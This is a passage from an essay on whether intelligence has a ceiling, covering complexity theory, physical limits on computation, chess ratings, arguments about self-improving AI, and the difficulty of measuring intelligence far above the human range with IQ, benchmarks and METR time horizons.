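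Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, which can be much shorter than the search that found them. A recent proof supports him on this. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about how hard some kinds of arithmetic are. The computer-checkable version of the proof has 73,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), so someone reading a line every ten seconds would finish in about 200 hours.

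Understanding a proof takes longer than reading it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on a problem that OpenAI's models solved in 2026. Aaronson, who is married to her, writes that she then spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof, with help from colleagues and an AI model, before giving talks on it. OpenAI had released 372 results on the same day. A team that spent three weeks on each result would need about 21 years to study them all.

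So people might be able to understand anything a machine discovers and still fall further behind every day. Some explanations would also be too long for anyone to read, because logicians have proved that some short theorems have no proof short enough to read in a lifetime. Deutsch can count this as only a difference in speed and memory, but his view sets no limit on how fast an agent could be. An agent that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would get through a forty-year career in about fifteen days.

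### Problems that take too long

Even when a program can solve a problem, it may need more time than anyone has. Suppose a host wants to divide 100 guests between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to do it, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 20 trillion years to try them all. But if somebody proposes a division and claims it separates 300 pairs, the host can check this in minutes.

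*P* is, roughly, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and *NP* is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most researchers think P and NP differ, which would mean that no quick method solves every case of the guest problem.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart, but Anthropic's paper states that it doesn't resolve P ≠ NP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade's view that resolving the original problem still requires new methods. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, explains that three known barriers rule out entire families of proof techniques.

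Supposed limits of this kind can also turn out to be false. Many computer scientists had assumed the *exponential time hypothesis*. It concerns a problem called 3SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold together. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported on 28 October that OpenAI had proved it false. The new method takes time that grows roughly like

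exp(n / √log n),

which is slower than exponential growth but still far from quick. For a thousand variables the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps, if we ignore constants.

Settling for a nearly perfect answer doesn't always help either. Moshkovitz had worked on the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which concerns sets of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, where the numbers wrap round as on a clock. The conjecture states that even when 99% of the equations can be true together, finding values that make 1% of them true is as hard as any problem in NP. For the host, a quick method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8% as many quarrelling pairs as the best arrangement does. Because the conjecture is true, earlier work implies that no quick method can guarantee 88% unless P = NP.

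That is a definite ceiling, and people reached it in 1995. It limits what a method can *guarantee* for every possible party, including the hardest, so a more intelligent host could still do better than we can at nearly every real one. Genewein and colleagues make the same point, that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing than the worst case requires. The travelling salesman problem is also as hard as any in NP, yet researchers found the shortest round trip through 85,900 places in 2006.

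Complexity theory rules out some feats for every agent if P ≠ NP, but it seldom shows whether a particular real problem is one of the hard cases.

### What physics allows

*Landauer's limit* is the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is about 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

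20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Comparing this with the brain requires converting bits into operations. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that one arithmetical operation on short numbers erases about ten bits, so twenty watts would allow about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The paper puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ per second over thirty years. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy also favours about 10¹⁵, within a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The limit is therefore about 670,000 times the middle estimate, 67 million times the lowest and 6,700 times the highest.

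The real gap may be smaller. The forum post *Brain Efficiency* points out that brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, and argues that an ordinary wire must lose at least Landauer's minimum energy in each of its smallest segments. If a typical operation had to send its bits through a thousand such segments, the factor of 670,000 would fall to about 670. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. *Reversible* computers, which would avoid erasing it, might use less energy than the limit, if anyone can build useful ones.

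Two other limits depend on mass and size. Under *Bremermann's limit*, a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. The *Bekenstein bound* is the most information that a region of a given radius and energy can hold. The table applies all three limits to something with the size, weight and power supply of a brain. The last column assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten bits per operation, and a few bits stored in each of 10¹⁴ synapses.

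| Limit | Maximum | Human brain, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer (20 watts, 37°C) | 6.7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second | 10¹⁶ |
| Bremermann (1.4 kg) | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits processed per second | 10¹⁶ |
| Bekenstein (1.4 kg, 7 cm radius) | 2.5 × 10⁴² bits stored | 10¹⁵ |

The Bekenstein bound implies an upper bound on intelligence for any region of finite size and energy, since a finite memory holds only finitely many programs. But nobody expects a machine to come near that bound, so it matters little in practice.

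A machine also needn't be as small as a brain or run on a brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Signals take longer to cross a larger machine, and none can travel faster than light, but brains are a long way from that limit too. The fastest nerve signals move at about 100 metres per second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain, while light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

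Davidson and colleagues estimate how much *effective compute* could grow, counting better software as if it were extra computing power. They think chips could become about a million times more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit. Production could grow 100,000-fold using the sunlight that falls on Earth, and another billionfold using all the Sun's output. Better software might contribute a further factor of 10¹³.

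The software figure is the least certain part of what they call a rough research note. Before GPT-6 existed, they assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, which is 10⁵ times as many as a human lifetime of learning. They then multiplied that ratio by between 10⁴ and 10¹² for possible improvements on the brain, and took the middle of the resulting range. If a system as good as the one they imagined needs only 10²⁶ operations, their method gives between 10⁶ and 10¹⁴ instead. Even the lowest of these leaves room for a lot of improvement. But a million times more effective compute need not make a system a million times more intelligent, on any scale.

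### What even a perfect mind could not do

Some limits restrict what an agent can achieve without restricting how intelligent it is. Weather forecasting is the usual example. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate will keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer. A perfect reasoner would make the best possible use of the available measurements, but it couldn't make up for missing ones.

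Experiments take time as well. If a drug needs four years of research and then a trial that follows patients for five years, an agent that did all the research in a second would cut the total from nine years to five. Genewein and colleagues expect this to hold back AI wherever a simulation isn't accurate enough to replace the experiment, as with living things and economies.

Intelligence can still reduce how many experiments someone needs and how long they take. Suppose one of a million blood samples contains a virus and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 1,400 years on average. A cleverer person could test a mixture of drops from half the remaining samples each day, which halves the possibilities every time and finds the infected sample in 20 days. Someone cleverer still could number the samples in binary and test 20 mixtures at once, one for each digit,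 with each mixture containing drops from every sample that has a 1 in that position. The results would give the infected sample's number after one day. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 20 tests, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 samples.

Genewein and colleagues concede that we can't easily infer from the limits they list whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

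### Chess ratings near perfect play

The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, suspects that intelligence levels off. His main example is chess, where programs overtook people but then improved more slowly near a rating "somewhere over 3,500". He expects AI in general to meet a limit like ours, but at some multiple of our level. In a comment on the post, the neurosurgeon Jeff Arle announced his paper *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis: Rethinking the Ceiling of AGI Cognition* (2025). An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches without crossing, so anyone who claims that intelligence has one must specify what the curve measures.

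In chess, the curve measures results against other players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A perfect player would therefore beat a very good program only in games where the program made a losing mistake, and would draw the rest. If this happens in a share w of their games, the perfect player averages (1 + w)/2 points, and the formula gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀((1 + w)/(1 − w)).

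| Share of games the program loses | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|
| 90% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 1% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.35 |

If a program draws all the games it doesn't lose, reducing its losses from one game in ten to one in a hundred gains it only about 31 Elo points. Ratings therefore flatten near the top even if programs keep reducing their mistakes at the same rate. Tournament organisers now often make programs start from unbalanced positions, because otherwise the best ones would draw nearly all their games.

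Howey is right that chess skill has a ceiling, but the ceiling comes from the game, so it is no evidence of a limit on how well one can design a vaccine. Humans are also far below it. A world champion rated 2800 would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against a program rated 3500. The size of Howey's "some multiple" also depends on the scale. A rating of 3500 is only 1.25 times 2800, but measured by expected points, the program is about 56 times as strong.

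### Slower progress without a ceiling

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than humans. He argues that the evidence for such sustained growth is weak, not that it is physically impossible. Rapid growth may not continue. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that, under one famous model, it would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion.

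One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a total increase of about three million times. Companies kept up this pace by putting far more people and money into the research, which Thorstad considers unsustainable. One of the main points in dispute is whether AI systems working as researchers could supply enough additional labour.

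Diminishing returns don't necessarily lead to a ceiling. The table shows two imaginary processes, one with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the other with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Steps | Total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | Total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 2.000 |

In both columns, each step adds less than the one before, but only the second process has an upper limit. The first eventually passes any number, although it takes about 272 million steps to pass 20.

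Ord discusses a standard model of growth in which the rate of progress is proportional to Aʳ, where A is the level reached so far. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, but A still rises without limit. Even when r is −999, A grows like time to the power 0.001. Doubling A then takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long as the process has already run, so in practice nobody could distinguish this growth from a ceiling. The model has a true ceiling only if something else is added, such as a shortage that grows until it cancels all further gains.

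Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is also about speed. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This limits the rate of progress, but a process that always runs ten times as fast will still reach every level it would have reached before, and sooner.

Ord develops this difference using the *generation time*, or how long one AI system takes to produce its successor. If the first doubling of capability takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't shrink toward zero, because some steps, such as designing a new chip-making process, need a minimum time. If no doubling can take less than a month, capability still grows 4,096-fold each year once doublings reach that pace,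 until something else stops it.

Thorstad's remaining doubt is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. As Ord's discussion of ratings shows, this depends partly on the scale. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, a player's strength rises by about 41% per doubling, or roughly as the square root of computing power. Thorstad is right that this gain is less than proportional, but if computing power grows exponentially over time, strength does too, at half the rate. He also finds linear gains in weather forecasting and protein folding, where performance isn't measured by ratings, so changing the rating scale doesn't answer his doubt there.

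Ord expects any explosive growth to level off eventually. It might level off far above human intelligence, or it might do so early if the first self-improving systems have some built-in limitation or later ones become too complicated to improve. He also warns that, without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will be explosive, because returns may later improve or worsen.

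## Whether tests can measure intelligence far above the human range

Howey's prediction that AI will level off at some multiple of the human level assumes that somebody could tell which multiple a machine had reached. A sceptic might doubt this and argue as follows:

1. A claim about a ceiling needs a scale to put the ceiling on.
2. Our scales of intelligence come from human scores.
3. A scale that comes from human scores has no tested meaning far above the human range.
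4. So claims about a ceiling far above us have no tested meaning.

The argument works well for IQ, but whether it works in general depends on whether minds can be compared in other ways.

### What an IQ of 160 means

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a representative sample of the general population, then converts the results into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The scores follow a bell curve, so about 84% of people score below 115 and 98% below 130. An IQ therefore expresses a person's rank in a population.

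An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 31,600 reaches it. Pearson's *WAIS-5 By the numbers* (2025) reports a sample of 2,020 people for the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used tests. We should expect a sample of that size to include 0.06 people with an IQ of 160 or more, or about one person in every sixteen samples. Each score compares a person only with others of a similar age, and the test covers ages 16 to 90, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 overview brochure*. In an age group of 200 people, the expected number falls to 0.006. The previous edition reported IQs up to 160, but scores that high are mostly extrapolated from the scores of people in the sample.

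The bell curve assigns a rarity to any IQ, however high:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

Among the roughly eight billion people alive, we shouldn't expect anyone to have an IQ of 200. Even if every star in the observable universe had a planet with ten billion people, we shouldn't expect to find an IQ of 300. We can calculate how many people we would have to search to find such a score, but not what someone with that score could do. The calculation also assumes that scores follow a bell curve that far out, which nobody has checked.

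An IQ of 300 has some meaning under an older definition, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old with an IQ of 300 would do as well as an average eighteen-year-old. But test results stop rising with age in early adulthood, so the definition doesn't work for adults or machines.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. On the bell curve for IQ, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number with about 39,000 digits. Bostrom points out that such an AI might consist only of special-purpose algorithms for answering standard test questions. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a 2003 experiment in which simple programs written by Sanghi and Dowe scored about as well as people on IQ tests. A high score is good evidence of a person's other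 abilities because psychologists have found that these abilities are correlated in people, but they need not be correlated in programs.

### Why a test stops measuring

A *test ceiling* is the level above which a test gives everyone about the same score, whatever their ability. *Item response theory*, the standard mathematics of testing, explains why tests have one. In its simplest form, it puts a person's ability θ and a question's difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

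P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance P of a correct answer is one half. The question's *information*, which is how much we learn about the person's ability from an answer, is P(1 − P). This is greatest when P is one half, because we learn little from an answer we could have predicted.

Every question in the table has a difficulty of 2. The last column is 4 divided by the information per question, which is the number of questions needed to estimate a person's ability with a standard error of half a unit.

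| Ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 6 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 8 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,622 |

Each question gives about a hundredth as much information about a person at 8 as about a person at 2. On a test of sixteen such questions, a person at 8 would get full marks 96% of the time and a person at 10 would do so 99.5% of the time, so an examiner could hardly tell them apart.

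Faulty questions make this worse. If the answer key is wrong for one question in a hundred, somebody at 8 will lose about four times as many marks to errors in the key as to their own mistakes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that some tests of AI systems have high error rates, which limit the score any system can reach.

Adding harder questions removes a test's ceiling. A question of difficulty 8 reveals as much about a person whose ability is 8 on the same scale as a question of difficulty 2 does about a person whose ability is 2. But examiners usually estimate difficulty from how often people answer correctly. If nobody in the sample can answer a question, examiners know only that it is too hard for that sample. To place it on the scale, they need somebody who sometimes gets it right.

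### Linking easy tests to hard ones

AI systems can now take the place of those missing people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 tests, although most models took only some of the tests. No single test could cover the whole range of ability. Strong recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of language understanding, while OpenAI's first two GPT models would score zero on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. But if one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and another takes the medium test and a hard one, researchers can use their scores on the medium test to put all three tests on one scale.

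On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. People wrote the questions, but the scale needs no human scores, so it is an exception to the premise that our scales come from them. Nothing in the method prevents the scale from continuing above the human range.

But the numbers are harder to interpret than an IQ of 115. The scale sets WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and uses that test to fix the size of a unit, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it is unclear what a score of 3 would mean. It suggests comparing gains with familiar ones, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but we can't learn from this what a system two jumps further on could do. The scale also reduces each model to one number, even though Anthropic's models did better on a programming test, and worse on one with images, than expected from their numbers.

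The top of such a scale is usually its least certain part. Few models do well on the newest tests, so there is little evidence of how hard those tests are, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says it has probably overestimated their difficulty. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each of 25 links has an error of about 0.1 units, the total error will typically be about 0.5 units if the errors are independent, and about 2.5 units if they are all in the same direction.

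### Measuring in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4's was about four minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that this method is item response theory with human time used as the measure of difficulty.

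In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. If the four-month doubling continued, time horizons would grow from 30 hours to 2,000, or about a year of full-time work, in about two years.

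*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. For tasks that take a year, the same exercise would take 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. METR already uses an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, because it had no valid human timings. They think extending the scale past about 30 hours will be difficult.

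Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the current ones.

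Measurements near the top of the range also depend more on how people analyse them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. When METR changed its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the new tasks measure a slightly different quantity. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tried different ways of handling uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. So we can be more confident that models are improving quickly than about the level they have reached,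 which we would need to know to locate a ceiling.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has equal intervals, so we can rank models but not say how much better one is than another. One of Lewis's examples is making scientific breakthroughs, where succeeding even occasionally would transform the world and succeeding more often would add comparatively little. A score that rose steadily from 0 to 100% would not show this difference.

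Measuring tasks by how long they take people also has a limit. It works for a machine that does a year of human work in an afternoon, and perhaps for one that does a lifetime's, but not for tasks that no person could ever complete.

### Contests and puzzles

We can find out which of two agents is better at something without human scores by having them compete. No person can play chess at a rating of 3500, but we know a program rated 3500 is stronger than one rated 3300 because it wins more of their games.

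If one side always wins, a contest can't show how large the gap in ability is, just as a question that is too easy can't. Go players address this by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start. The number of stones that makes the game even measures the gap, even between a person and a much stronger program. Limiting the stronger side's thinking time can serve the same purpose. But a contest compares only the agents that take part, and the results may not form a ranking, because one agent may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors.

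An examiner can also use puzzles with adjustable difficulty. For example, the examiner can multiply two secret prime numbers and ask the test-taker to find them from the product. Longer primes make the puzzle harder, at least by the usual methods, and the examiner can check an answer with a single multiplication, even when no person could factor the product.

The weakness of adjustable puzzles is that their difficulty depends on the method used to solve them. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one by one takes a long time, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can do it in a minute. Similarly, a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers that are too long for ordinary computers to factor in practice. Once someone discovered such a method, the length of a number would no longer be a good measure of how hard it is to factor, although we would certainly notice the discovery.

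*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, describes a more general test that doesn't use human norms. The test estimates something close to the Legg–Hutter score by generating short programs at random and using each as an environment. Each program takes the agent's action as input, runs for up to 1,000 steps, and outputs a reward and an observation. The test reverses the sign of the rewards in half of the environments, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

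Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 of these programs. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, their scores were in the expected order, with the simplest learner last and an approximation of AIXI first. The approximation also scored higher when it put more effort into planning. When Legg and Veness inspected programs with about 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to them. They could still score the agents, because the programs calculate the rewards automatically.

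This test also has a ceiling in practice. Nearly 40% of its programs have ten symbols or fewer, and very long ones are rare, so two agents that can both handle anything of ordinary length will get almost the same score. Measuring an environment's exact complexity also quickly becomes impractical. For an earlier test that used sequences of symbols, working out the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

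A more serious doubt is whether such tests measure what we mean by intelligence. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple learning program on a test with small, randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness suspect that patterns this random suit algorithms better than people. If so, a machine could score far above us on the test without being more intelligent in any sense we care about.

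### Counting bits of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how good an outcome an agent achieves on any task. He counts the possible outcomes that the agent would consider at least as good as the one it got, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. If the result is one in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. One in about a million is 20 bits.

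For example, a courier with ten places to visit can choose among 181,440 round trips. Finding the shortest takes about 17.5 bits. With 60 places, it takes about 265 bits. The same calculation works for any number of places, and because it uses no human scores, it can describe results that no person could achieve.

But the number of bits can be a poor guide to intelligence, because it measures how rare a result is among all the possibilities, while the intelligence needed depends on whether there is an easy way to find that result. Putting a shuffled pack of 52 cards in order means reaching one arrangement out of about 8 × 10⁶⁷, which is 226 bits, yet a child can do it in a few minutes. Guessing the six-digit code of a safe is only 20 bits, but without clues even a genius can only try the codes one by one.

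A comment on the essay makes a similar objection using checkers. A program can now play checkers provably correctly, which would suggest that playing it well requires no optimisation power at all. Chess might look equally pointless to a mind far above ours. Measured optimisation power also depends on what we compare the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several such measures, starts from a distribution of what would happen by default. Somebody has to choose that distribution, as with the reference machine for the Legg–Hutter score.

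### Proofs that nobody had found

Many mathematical problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof this way doesn't require understanding why it works, so a laptop can check a proof that no human could have found.

In November 2026, Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language for checking proofs, was ready the next day. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 167 years after Riemann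 proposed it.

On these problems, AI systems did better than any human had. We know this without giving the systems an IQ test or being able to find the proofs ourselves. People still have to make sure that the statement the checker accepted is the one they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

The proofs don't show how far above us the systems are. Mathematicians might have proved VP ≠ VNP in another ten years or never, and the AI systems used what people had already discovered. However, we can compare two systems by giving them the same open problems and the same computing time. If one proves everything the other does and more, it dominates the other on that list, whether or not any human can prove any of it.

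Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If neither system proves P ≠ NP, the proof may be beyond them, they may have needed more time, or P may equal NP. Such problems can therefore show that an agent has reached some level, but they can seldom show that it could go no higher.

Many abilities don't produce anything a program can check. According to Newsroom America, METR's update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

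Human judges could recognise those weaknesses, but they might not recognise judgement better than their own. Suppose ten experts rate each argument, and a model is marked on how closely its ratings match their average. A model that always matched the average would get the highest mark, while one with better judgement would lose marks wherever the average was wrong. The test therefore can't measure judgement above the experts' level, even with harder arguments.

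Sometimes we can measure an agent's judgement by waiting to see how its choices turn out, though this is slow. A research proposal that experts dismiss may lead to a cure ten years later, and an agent that repeatedly picked such proposals would have shown better judgement than the experts.

### What follows for a ceiling

The sceptic needs a further argument to get from tests that can't measure a level of intelligence to the conclusion that nothing can. Concluding that the level doesn't exist would take another argument. Temperature shows why. Mercury boils at 357°C, so an ordinary mercury thermometer can't measure the temperature of molten iron, which is about 1,540°C. Molten iron was just as hot before anyone could measure it, and people later did so with other instruments, which they could compare with mercury thermometers at temperatures where both worked.

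Temperature is easier to measure than intelligence because physics has a theory of what makes intervals of temperature equal. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. We may only ever be able to rank very intelligent minds, and perhaps only on some tasks, but we could still ask whether any possible mind would beat the highest-ranked one on a given task.

People can also know that a ceiling exists without testing anybody. We know the ceiling in tic-tac-toe from analyzing the game, not from testing better and better players. There is also a proof that no method can guarantee finding one infected blood sample among a million in fewer than 20 tests, and it applies to any mind, including those more intelligent than anyone we could test.

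For intelligence in general, nobody has such a proof, and the difficulty of measurement counts equally against people who assert a ceiling and people who deny one. Suppose the scores of AI systems rise for years and then stop. People who believe in a ceiling can say that AI has reached it, while others can say that progress has paused or that the test has run out of hard questions. Harder questions might rule out the last explanation, but more years of flat scores would never completely rule out a pause. If scores start rising again, those who believe in a ceiling can say that it is higher.

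So neither Howey's "some multiple" of the human level nor a prediction that AI will become a million times more intelligent than us describes anything we could observe. A prediction that no machine will ever prove P ≠ NP is much clearer, and a single proof would refute it. The 2026 proofs have already refuted the claim that machines can't solve mathematical problems that defeated every human who tried. But they can't refute the claim that there is a ceiling somewhere above every system built so far. Nor can they establish the opposite claim, that for every possible mind there could be a better one, which covers infinitely many minds when we can test only finitely many.
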